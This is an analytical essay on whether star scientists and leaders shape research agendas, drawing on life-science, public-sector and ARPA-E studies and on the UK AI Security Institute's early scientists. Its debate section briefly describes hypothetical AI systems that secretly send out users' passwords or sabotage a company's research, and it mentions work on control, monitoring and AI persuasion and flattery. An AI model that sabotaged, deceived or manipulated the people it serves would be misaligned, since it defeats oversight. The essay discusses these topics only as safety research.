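The study covers 452 American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. About half died after a long illness, a group that the earlier study of 112 sudden deaths excluded.

A discipline such as immunology is too big to show the effect of one person, so Azoulay and colleagues built smaller subfields, each around a single paper. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Then they collected the articles that PubMed, a database of medical research, lists as related to each one. PubMed's algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, not citations or collaborations. This matters because a subfield based on citations to the star would have shrunk automatically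 if people had stopped citing the star.

For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in the preceding five years and so had 12 subfields. One of these papers, on how yeast forms spores, has 72 related articles. The full sample has 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 articles each by the time the star died. A star's subfields rarely had many articles in common.

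For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues used papers by living stars that appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. The two stars' ages could differ by no more than five years. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos. The comparison subfields averaged 77 articles, although the researchers had not matched them on size. Publication trends in the two groups were also similar until the death.

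### Fewer articles from collaborators, more from outsiders

In this study, a collaborator is anyone who had ever published with the star, and everyone else is an outsider. The counts leave out the star's own papers.

Relative to the comparison group, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield after the death, and outsiders published 8.6% more. Both changes grew over time. The number of NIH grants behind collaborators' work also fell by about 23%, and the number behind outsiders' work rose by about 12%.

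Collaborators had written only about 11% of a subfield's articles, so a small percentage rise in outsiders' output outweighs the drop in collaborators' output. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 articles, collaborators' output falls from 11 to about 9 and outsiders' rises from 89 to about 97, for a total of roughly 105. The study's direct estimate of the overall change is a 5.2% rise, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

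The collaborators' 20.7% fall is much larger than the 5 to 8% fall in coauthors' total output that the earlier study found. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many collaborators moved to other topics instead of working less. A living star may therefore keep some colleagues on a subject they would otherwise leave.

An unusually large share of the extra articles by outsiders were highly cited. The percentages below follow from the study's coefficients. The changes in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

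| Citation rank among all articles of the same year | Change in outsiders' articles |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The new articles addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of outsiders' articles that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it showed no increase. Articles that did not cite the star's work rose by 16%, compared with 8% for those that did. The new articles also relied on more recent research.

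Azoulay and colleagues describe many small changes, in which new ideas gain ground without necessarily eclipsing the old ones. Their index of how far new work displaces earlier work showed no radical break.

Most of the increase came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were mainly working scientists from other subfields rather than beginners. The star's established rivals contributed surprisingly little.

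### Deference and deliberate gatekeeping

Gatekeeping is control over who enters a field, through journals, grants, jobs or reputation. A star can do this deliberately by rejecting papers and grant applications. But outsiders may also stay away out of deference, because they expect to lose if they challenge someone so eminent.

Few of the stars had formal power to reject grant applications or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal. Excluding these six hardly changed the results. In the abstract of the published study, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders "appear reluctant to challenge leadership" while the star is alive.

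The rise in outsiders' articles was also larger when the dead star had been more eminent, at about 13% for stars with above-median citations and 4% for the rest, which is consistent with deference. The gap was wider for grant money, at 18% against 1%. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these are correlations, because eminent stars may have worked in fields that differed in other ways.

The funding result has another possible explanation. When a scientist with very large grants dies, other people can compete for that money, and it may have drawn some outsiders who had never been afraid of the star.

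Stars can also block people without holding a post, by writing a hostile anonymous review or warning a department against a candidate. The study has no records of either. Its figures are therefore strong evidence against deliberate gatekeeping by editors and panel members, but they don't prove that deference explains the rest.

Some fields stayed hard to enter after the star died. To study this, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields of the more highly cited stars at the median of each of six measures. The table shows the rise in outsiders' articles in each half, again calculated from the coefficients.

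| Barrier | Measure before the death | Rise where the measure was low | Rise where it was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Similarity of the subfield's articles to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Intellectual | Share of references to the subfield itself | 17% | 10% |
| Social | Tendency of coauthors to form closed groups | 14% | 7% |
| Resource | Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
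| Resource | Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Resource | Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The intellectual barriers are agreed questions and methods that a newcomer would have to learn or challenge. The social barrier is a tight group whose members mostly write papers with one another and may review one another's work. The resource barriers are the surviving collaborators' influence over journals and money. Editorials serve as a proxy for editorial posts because there are no good records of who edited which journal for the whole period.

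All six comparisons point the same way, but many of the differences are uncertain. The −8% estimate comes from only 1,552 subfields, and the true effect could easily be zero. Even so, the pattern suggests that deliberate gatekeeping by a star's allies may matter more than deliberate gatekeeping by the star. At an AI safety institute, those allies would include the people a chief scientist had hired.

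### Whether stars stay too long

In the 2018 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars who control their fields tend to keep their position "a bit too long", but that stars were very unlikely to be a net loss to science. The published version dropped the claim about staying too long and called the implications for society ambiguous, which is a better reading of the evidence.

The outsiders did not publish more in total, however, so the new articles at least partly replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Nobody knows what those subfields lost. The new articles' high citation counts suggest that the exchange was worthwhile, although citations measure attention, and scientists who arrive from another field may bring readers with them.

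We also can't safely infer what a living star does from what happens after a star dies, because that assumes the newcomers had been kept out. Some may have had no reason to enter the field while the star was answering its important questions. If a great yeast biologist is about to solve a problem, other researchers may sensibly work on something else. It is hard to tell from the data whether newcomers had been blocked or came because the death left important questions for others to answer.

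A star's death also shows only how they affected the field near the end of their life. The rise was largest where the star's own programme had been losing momentum, and such a field may have depended on the same person for its best ideas 20 years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues make a similar point about judging stars by their final years.

The results on age fit the "too long" claim poorly. Stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect, while the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. If the main problem were that stars stay too long, the most outsiders should have been waiting to enter when the oldest stars died. Perhaps outsiders had already begun to move in as those stars slowed down, but that would mean some fields renew themselves before their stars die.

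Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field settle on shared assumptions and methods, so that people can build on one another's results. The prospect of shaping a field may also encourage scientists to take risks. These arguments have some force in AI safety, which is young and still lacks agreed ways to test for many dangers. They would justify some common standards, but not excluding rival approaches for decades.

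### How far the result carries over to AI

Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields structured differently from the life sciences, which consist largely of small, fairly separate subfields. They expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, because whoever controls the equipment can decide who takes over.

An institute leader who controls access to computing power and unreleased models could keep people out more effectively than a famous biologist could, even without being famous. The study provides only a rough check on this. In the 10% of subfields that relied most on clinical trials, which need large organisations, the effects were about the same size as elsewhere, but the estimates were imprecise.

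Formal rules can also keep newcomers out of computer science. In January 2026 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, tightened its endorsement policy, under which established authors vouch for new ones. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) estimates that the number of newcomers then fell by 21% in computer science and by almost half in economics and quantitative biology. The changes in physics and mathematics were too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the missing papers may have been poor, so the fall doesn't measure lost science. It does show that a rule change can reduce entry quickly, whereas the entry that followed a star's death built up over years.

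Machine learning also changed direction while its established researchers were still alive. After about 2012, deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) displaced many older methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and found a "rigidity penalty" for those who failed to adapt. The penalty is unlikely to be explained by researchers dropping out of the data. Adapting would look better than it was if those who adapted and failed had dropped out, but the researchers who disappeared were mostly junior people with weak records, however persistent they had been.

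This is compatible with the biology results. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory. They think stars have more influence over ordinary research, where no single result is decisive. Deep learning won partly because anyone could see its scores on shared tests. Much of AI safety lacks tests this clear. For instance, it is hard to show that one method of overseeing a very capable future system is better than another, so a respected scientist's opinion may count for more on such questions.

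### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A leader can change an institute's agenda only if other people change what they work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get medical researchers to do this.

Most applicants for NIH grants choose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for calls for applications on topics it chooses. Myers used PubMed's similarity algorithm to score how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, and compared how similarity and money affected who applied. Across about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800.

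Expected funding had to rise roughly fourfold to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A more typical one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. It would take the fourfold increase to make the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue trial, although both are vaccine studies in monkeys.

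Interest in a call was heavily concentrated among the people already closest to it. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers gives several reasons why changing topic is so costly: a single piece of laboratory equipment can easily cost more than $100,000, specialised knowledge is hard to transfer, and scientists care what they work on. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because the agency often uses these calls to fill gaps in its portfolio. If scientists also avoided those topics for other reasons, part of the extra money compensated them for that.

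Targeted funding may still be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra expense.

Salaried staff can't ignore an assignment from an institute's chief scientist as easily as professors can ignore an NIH call for proposals. AI researchers also use much the same computers whatever they study, so equipment should be less of an obstacle to changing topics. But an expert in cyberattacks still needs time to become useful in alignment, and someone who dislikes the new topic can often find a better-paid job at a company. No comparable estimate exists for the staff of an AI safety institute.

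Hiring people who already work on a topic is probably easier than getting other researchers to switch to it. An institute's first scientific leaders therefore have an unusual opportunity to shape its agenda, because they have many posts to fill and few established specialists to redirect. A successor who inherits 100 specialists has less room to change the agenda, even with the same title and a better publication record.

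Grants to outside researchers have a similar limit. AISI's calls for proposals will mostly attract researchers who already work on related topics. Whoever writes the calls can decide which of these specialists get money, but would find it much harder to attract many people from other areas.

The difficulty of switching topics may also help explain why star scientists' topics survived their deaths as well as they did. After the 20.7% fall, collaborators were still producing almost four-fifths of the articles expected from the comparison group. Some may have believed in the work, and others may have found it too hard to leave. The same difficulty could keep an institute's agenda going after its chief scientist leaves.

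## How much the heads of public organisations matter

A chief scientist has managerial influence through authority over an institute's people, budgets and procedures, and this authority passes to the next holder of the post. Scientific influence comes from a person's ideas, judgement and reputation. Economists have measured managerial influence in government mainly by following officials who move between units. If results improve wherever a manager goes, the manager is probably part of the reason.

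### Benefit claims and public purchases

*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) used this method on Italy's social security agency, which handles pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. The data cover 851 managers and 494 offices between 2011 and 2017. An office's productivity is the number of claims it processes per worker, with harder claims counting for more. About a quarter of the managers ran more than one office, partly because an anti-corruption law makes managers of the main offices move every five years.

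A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five in six colleagues) raised an office's productivity by 10%. Differences between managers explained about 9% of the variation in productivity, a third as much as lasting differences between offices did.

About three-quarters of the 10% gain came from offices doing the same work with fewer people. Managers had almost no power to hire or fire, but older staff tended to retire when a better manager took over. Fenizia estimates that when managerial talent rose by 10%, an office's workforce shrank by 4.9% within six quarters, while its output rose by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero. Anecdotes suggest that better managers gave the most prestigious and best-paid tasks to more productive juniors, and that some senior staff then left. The quality of the work did not suffer. But a safety institute that lost its most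 experienced testers could easily be worse off, even if its output per head went up.

The differences were larger among the officers who buy goods for Russian schools, hospitals and ministries. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) compared prices across 16 million purchases of closely matched items. The average officer bought for about five organisations, so the researchers could separate the officer's effect from the organisation's. Together, officers and organisations explained 39% of the variation in prices, with each accounting for about half of that. When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average.

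Best and colleagues studied procurement officers, who carry out policy but don't run organisations. The same policy can have very different results depending on who applies it. For part of each year, the Russian government gave domestic goods an advantage in auctions. The study estimates that this reduced prices by 12% where the least effective quarter of officials applied it, and by only 0.7% where the most effective quarter did. Even under a detailed mandate, then, the people below the minister can affect the results.

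Both studies suggest that individuals caused the changes in performance. Performance changed when the new person arrived and not before, and switching to a better person helped about as much as switching to a worse one hurt. This pattern would be unlikely if the best people had just moved to units that were already improving.

### Chief executives of English hospitals

Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, used a similar method on English public hospitals and found that chief executives had little effect. They followed 95 chief executives who had each run at least two hospitals between 2000 and 2013, usually for two years or more at each. They examined 16 measures, including staffing, waiting times, deaths after heart attacks, staff satisfaction and financial surplus.

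Janke and colleagues found that hospitals' chief executives explained 1.7% of the variation in clinical results, while chief executives reassigned to hospitals at random in the data explained 2.0%. A standard statistical test found significant differences between the real chief executives, but it also found them in all 100 random reassignments. The test was apparently detecting good and bad periods at particular hospitals, whoever was in charge.

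A chief executive's results at one hospital also barely predicted their results at the next. Pay was more consistent, as those who earned more than expected in one post tended to do so again. The performance data don't support hospital boards' evident belief that some chief executives were better than others.

This is good evidence that chief executives of English hospitals did not carry a general ability to improve hospitals from one job to another. They could still have mattered, since a person might do well at a hospital that suited them and badly elsewhere. That limits what we can infer about AI safety institutes, which choose a scientific leader for one particular job.

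Evidence from Chile also suggests that hospital heads can matter. Otero and Muñoz (2022), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform that made candidates compete for the top post in public hospitals. They estimate that it reduced hospital mortality by about 8%, or 7% in another version of the study. They used difference-in-differences, so a causal reading is reasonable, though they measured the effect of changing how hospital heads were chosen.

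### Why the results differ

| | Italian office managers | Russian procurement officers | English chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of unit | About 16 staff in a local branch, 115 in a main office | One purchase at a time | About 4,500 staff |
| Task | Process benefit claims | Buy a specified item cheaply | Treat patients, cut waiting times and balance the budget |
| Could influence | Who does which work | How the auction runs and which bidders qualify | Daily operations and finances |
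| Could not change | Hiring rules | Procurement law | National pay scales for clinical staff, government targets |

Size is the obvious explanation, since the average hospital has about 40 times as many staff as a main Italian office. Fenizia found no sign that managers mattered less in larger offices, but this was a weak test, and even the largest group of offices was small compared with hospitals. AI safety institutes are closer in size to the Italian offices, since AISI's £66 million a year would pay for far fewer than the roughly 4,500 staff of an average hospital.

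An institute, though, is closer in complexity to a hospital than to the Italian agency, which could count its output and paid managers a bonus for producing more. A hospital has several aims that can conflict, and its head depends on specialists whose work is hard to monitor. The head of a research institute has much the same difficulty, and also lacks measures like death rates or waiting lists to show whether the institute is improving.

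English hospital chief executives had more formal power over staff and budgets than Italian managers, yet they had less measurable effect. This may be because their decisions affected results less directly. An Italian manager decides who processes which claims, and a Russian officer helps decide which firms can bid. A hospital chief executive's decisions pass through several layers of management and then depend on doctors and nurses to carry them out.

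Political pressure may also have limited the chief executives' freedom. They could lose their jobs for missing an important government target. Janke and colleagues suggest that some may have concentrated on meeting these targets and keeping bad news away from ministers rather than on longer-term improvements, but they did not test this explanation.

Tenure probably matters too. The chief executives in the English data spent an average of only 3.7 years in a post. Among the 95 who moved, ten years in a post was associated with staff satisfaction and finances about a quarter of a standard deviation better than expected, but had no clear link with clinical results. This doesn't prove that longer tenure improves a hospital, because successful leaders may keep their jobs for longer.

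In the Italian offices, by contrast, productivity reached its new level one quarter after a better manager arrived. How long a leader takes to improve results therefore depends on the work. A manager can reassign benefit claims in an afternoon, but recruiting a research team and getting reliable results from it can take years.

### Whether the leader should be an expert

In research organisations, the choice of leader also matters because one who understands the research may make better decisions about it. In *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities*, Goodall (2009) found that a university's research quality improved, on average, some years after it appointed an accomplished scholar as its head.

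The delay fits the idea that leaders of research bodies need time to have an effect. But the finding is an association, with the same selection problem as studies of star hires. Following the same leaders from one university to another would help reduce this problem, although few people lead more than one university.

Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads, many of whom thought leaders must have the power to choose their own top team (*Why it matters who leads research universities*, VoxEU). University heads in mainland Europe often lack this power because faculty committees have more control over them. The interviews suggest that the benefit of a leader's scholarly distinction depends partly on managerial authority, because a leader who can recognise good research still needs the power to appoint the people who do it.

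The hospital studies offer less support for expert leadership. In Chile, the reform replaced older doctors without management training with younger people who had studied management, and Otero and Muñoz found that the fall in deaths came from hospitals whose new heads had management qualifications. In England, chief executives with clinical training had better clinical results in teaching hospitals, where expertise should be most useful, but those with private-sector experience did just as well there. Janke and colleagues tested 80 such combinations of leader, hospital and outcome. About four should have been statistically significant by chance, and seven were, so this is weak evidence for expert leadership.

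The Chilean and university results are compatible, because the doctors in Chile lacked management training, whereas university heads have usually run a department or faculty first. Neither study compares an expert who can manage with an equally good manager who knows little about the subject, which is the comparison most useful to an institute. Many institutes avoid the choice by appointing both a director and a chief scientist. This makes sense but leaves open which of them controls the staff and the money.

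### Programme directors who choose the projects

The studies of Italian managers and Russian officers measure how well people do a set task, so they provide little evidence about how leaders set an agenda. The managers didn't choose which claims arrived, and the officers didn't decide what their clients needed. A better comparison is ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, where programme directors have unusual power over what it funds.

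Most public funders award a grant and then largely leave the researchers alone. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E staff can also extend a project, cut its budget or end it early. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues add that programme directors design the programmes themselves. A director can therefore start a line of research, pick the teams and move money away from those that disappoint.

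In another study, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare the projects its directors chose with those that traditional peer review would have selected. The directors tended to fund proposals that the expert reviewers disagreed about, and they seemed to prefer those that reviewers had called "creative". These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

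The directors' choices differed from the reviewers' recommendations, which is fairly direct evidence that individual discretion changes what an agency funds. It is weaker evidence that any particular director matters. If everyone who takes the job likes risky proposals, the agency's rules and culture may explain their choices better than the individuals do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the choices of different directors faced with similar proposals.

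It is even harder to tell whether the directors' choices lead to better technology. *Know when to fold ‘em* calls itself an empirical description and does not support a causal claim about results. In a 2019 presentation, Fuchs called a large-scale causal evaluation of the ARPA model "elusive", partly because one success can justify many failures and may take longer to appear than politicians are willing to wait. Safety research has the same problem. An institute might spend five years on a control method that becomes valuable only once AI systems are much more capable.

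ARPA-E also shows that people can have influence even in short terms. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and have a great deal of autonomy. Three years is slightly less than the average English chief executive spent in a post, but a programme director can commit money to a new topic early in the term without first having to change the habits of 4,500 people.

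### What to expect at AI safety institutes

These studies suggest that a scientist who allocates staff and grants should have more influence on an institute's agenda than a figurehead, even a much more famous one. A famous adviser may still attract recruits and give ministers confidence in the institute. But if other people decide which teams get new posts, the adviser's favourite topic may be mentioned in the strategy but have very few researchers working on it.

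The most influential scientist may therefore be someone with a modest title. The team leaders AISI advertised for in 2025, who could propose and build a new team, are more like ARPA-E's programme directors than a chair or an advisory board member is. To judge a chief scientist's influence, it would help to know whether they can approve posts, choose between grant proposals and close failing projects.

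Short tenure should weaken a leader's effect, especially where the leader has to persuade ministers, wait for a budget and recruit specialists before work can begin. The rapid changes of leader at the US institute should therefore have left each of them with little lasting influence. Short tenure should matter less where a leader can hire early and award multi-year grants.

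## Britain's AI Security Institute and its founding scientists, 2023 to 2026

AISI is the best place to look for a scientist's influence on a government institute because it has had enough money to pursue topics that ministers didn't ask for, and several of its early leaders arrived with well-known research interests. These scientists appear to have strongly influenced how AISI studies the possible loss of human control over AI. Ministers chose most of its work on weapons, hacking and crime.

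### From taskforce to institute

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) traces AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. That year the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, chaired by Ian Hogarth. In November, at a summit in Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the permanent institute that replaced it.

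Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, and after joining he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay.

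Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI hired senior people from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 other researchers. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026.

The junior and senior researchers arrived at about the same time, which fits the evidence from biology that star scientists attract good recruits. But AISI's money and access to models would probably have attracted many of them anyway. To isolate one scientist's effect on recruitment, we would need to know who applied before and after each appointment.

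### The scientists and their powers

Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who studies how neural networks can estimate their own uncertainty, became the taskforce's research director in 2023. His influence is the hardest to trace. HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for analysing test results that AISI released in May 2025, is weak evidence of it. Gal made his name with Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as evidence comes in, but statisticians everywhere use them.

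Geoffrey Irving was the best-known alignment researcher in the group and had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution, the nonprofit he now leads, credits him with an important early role in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Irving writes in his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute as a research director and started in April 2024. He was chief scientist by that October.

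At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). By the end, 20% concerned alignment and the rest was spread across most of AISI's research teams.

One of these teams was Model Transparency, which studies whether tests and monitoring stay reliable as models become harder to understand. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement that closed in June 2026, describes the team as "led by Joseph Bloom, advised by Geoffrey Irving". Irving could therefore influence the work through advice, but Bloom ran the team, and its research scientists were to propose and design experiments themselves. Irving's name may have attracted applicants even though he had already announced that he was leaving.

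Irving also contributed to policy. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that leading AI companies made in May 2024.

Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford who had worked at Google DeepMind, also joined as a research director. He studies how people think and make decisions, an unusual background among the leaders of AI safety institutes.

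Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team, and became AISI's chief technology officer in spring 2024. She later became the prime minister's AI adviser as well, so she could take the institute's findings straight to Downing Street and learn early what the prime minister wanted. This probably gave her more political influence than any of the scientists had, and it came from her posts rather than her citations. As adviser, she also worked well beyond AI safety, including on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on AI Growth Zones across Britain, according to the Cabinet Office.

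### Safety cases

Irving started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived. In August 2024 AISI announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of control. That November it published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, using offensive hacking as the example. In February 2025 it published further papers on how safety cases could help companies carry out their own safety plans.

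Irving's earlier research was mostly about ways of training AI systems, so safety cases don't match his past work, which is one of the four tests of influence. The idea also had an obvious source in Britain, where regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Yet Irving founded the team, which is more direct evidence of his influence than any of the four tests provides. The tests can miss the influence of a scientist who takes up a new subject after joining an institute.

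Irving writes that AISI split the team into several teams because different risks need different work. Where companies agree on a danger and have defences in place, AISI can test those defences. Loss of control is harder, because experts disagree about how plausible it is and what form it would take. AISI's blog had no posts under the heading "Safety Cases" after February 2025, but safety cases still appeared in other teams' work.

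### Debate

Debate is the clearest example of a topic that Irving brought with him. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check themselves.

Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's claims. A human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so honesty becomes the best strategy.

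In an invented example, an AI system has written a 10,000-line program, and one line secretly sends users' passwords to a stranger. The judge doesn't have time to read the whole program. A second system, which wins if it can prove there is a fault, identifies which half of the program contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After 14 rounds, only one line is left, and the judge can read it to see which system was right. A program twice as long would need only one more round.

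This works because the fault is in one place. If a plan fails because of the way a hundred reasonable steps combine, an honest critic may know that something is wrong without being able to point to it. Human judges may also prefer a confident speaker to a correct one. Resolution's founders add that debate is useless if training never gets the systems to adopt honesty, even if honesty is the best strategy in theory.

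At AISI, Irving and his colleagues combined debate with safety cases. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To conclude that the system is safe enough, the company would have to show four things:

- Training has made the system good at debate.
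- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors in the work it gives the system.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and nobody can yet establish all four for a very capable system, so it is more a research plan than a usable proof of safety.

Debate clearly meets three of the tests: Irving had worked on it for years, AISI took it up after he arrived, and no minister had asked for it. The comparison with other institutes is less useful. The American institute is the obvious comparison, but its head of AI safety from 2024 was Christiano, Irving's coauthor on the 2018 paper. If the Americans had also studied debate, the same influence might have been the reason.

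Debate was probably a small part of AISI's work. The institute published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026, and none has "debate" in its title. Theoretical papers often appear elsewhere, so the blog understates the work on debate, but most of what AISI publicised was testing.

### Grants for alignment

Irving's interests may have had a wider effect through grants. AISI's first large scheme, which opened in October 2024, offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on making society safer as AI spreads, and funded 20 projects. The next scheme, the Alignment Project, is much bigger. It funds alignment research with grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. By February 2026 it had chosen its first 60 projects and had £27 million in total funding.

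AISI's Alignment Team ran the fund, with advice from outside experts. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists Bengio and two theoretical computer scientists, Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, among the advisers. Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Debate draws on the same branch of mathematics, so Goldwasser is well placed to judge proposals about it.

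But the fund has always been open to work other than debate, including ideas from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. AISI's decision to devote its largest grants to alignment fits Irving's priorities, but by 2025 many other people also thought the field needed money.

Some of the £27 million came from outside the government. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. This slightly complicates the idea that ministers control the budget, because a research team with a persuasive plan can raise money elsewhere. However, the money may have been easier to raise because the British government backed the fund. OpenAI also makes some of the models that AISI tests, and an institute that depended heavily on such gifts would find it harder to criticise its donors.

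### Persuasion

AISI's research on persuasion is the work most likely to show Summerfield's influence. Its Human Influence team studies how AI might manipulate or deceive people. The team's first blog post, in September 2024, reported a study of whether people want AI systems to be more like humans. A year later the team published a large study of how people use chatbots for political information. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the team's experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive, with Summerfield as the last-named author. More recent work has examined flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask.

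Summerfield's earlier work is a good but not exact match. At DeepMind he had worked on a system that helped people with opposing political views find statements they could agree on. That project also involved experiments on how AI-written text affects people's opinions, but its purpose was to reduce conflict, not to measure manipulation.

AISI would probably have studied the subject in some form without Summerfield. The government's founding paper for the institute, in November 2023, had already included AI's effects on society among the subjects to study. Britain and the United States both held national elections in 2024, and researchers in many places were worried about AI propaganda. Summerfield more likely influenced the method, because cognitive scientists know how to run large experiments on human volunteers. A computer scientist in the same post might have tested only the models.

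### What ministers decided

From the beginning, the government wanted AISI to test for dangerous uses of AI. The institute was already testing unreleased models by February 2024, two months before Irving started. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology and the ability of AI systems to act on their own. The founding paper had called for this kind of work, so it can be explained without the influence of any particular scientist.

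In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. No AISI blog title had mentioned crime before then. Since then, the institute has published work on how AI might help future criminals, on fraud and on child sexual abuse material. Evidence that a minister influenced the institute's research topics is rarely clearer than this.

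AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, shows how the priorities looked three months after the change. It lists six areas of risk:

- hacking
- science with both peaceful and harmful uses
- crime
- autonomous systems
- society's resilience to AI
- human influence

AISI gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and said its list of risks might change after advice from across government. It also favoured solutions that a government body was best placed to provide. These criteria limit what the scientists can study but still leave them a lot of choice, since a study of political persuasion and a mathematical theory of honest debate can both meet them.

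AISI continued to research loss of control after it adopted its security focus. It published its first blog post on control in April 2025, two months after the name change, and launched the Alignment Project later that year. It also expanded its Red Team, which tests the defences of AI systems by attacking them.

The scientists may have protected this work by presenting it as a security matter, which it partly is. Irving offers another explanation, writing that the institute met less friction from the rest of government over time because good results earned it more freedom. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited the results it released within a week. Success on ministers' priorities may give an institute room for other work.

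The control programme doesn't fit either explanation well. Loss of control was among the dangers in the founding paper, but the approach came largely from Redwood Research, an American nonprofit. Irving welcomed the work and advised on it but didn't invent the approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted the kind of monitoring the programme studied, so the idea was spreading through the field.

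The table applies three of the tests to AISI's main topics. It leaves out the comparison with other institutes because so few have had the money to choose their topics freely.

| Topic | Match with a leader's earlier work | When AISI took it up | Did the mandate require it? | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Close (Irving) | After he started | No | Irving |
| Safety cases | None | Soon after Irving started | No | Irving |
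| Persuasion | Partial (Summerfield) | After he joined | Only the broad subject | Summerfield, on a theme the government set |
| Control | None | After Irving started | Only the broad subject | Researchers elsewhere |
| Hacking and biological misuse | None | Before Irving started | Yes | Ministers |
| Criminal misuse | None | After the 2025 name change | Yes | Ministers |

### The departures of 2026

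Irving announced in May 2026 that he would soon leave AISI and return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research.

People rarely criticise an employer in a farewell post, so Irving's may not give all his reasons for leaving. But if he did leave for family reasons, changes at the institute didn't cause his departure, which makes it better evidence than most resignations of how much a star researcher shapes an institute. He also left before the government moved AISI to a new department.

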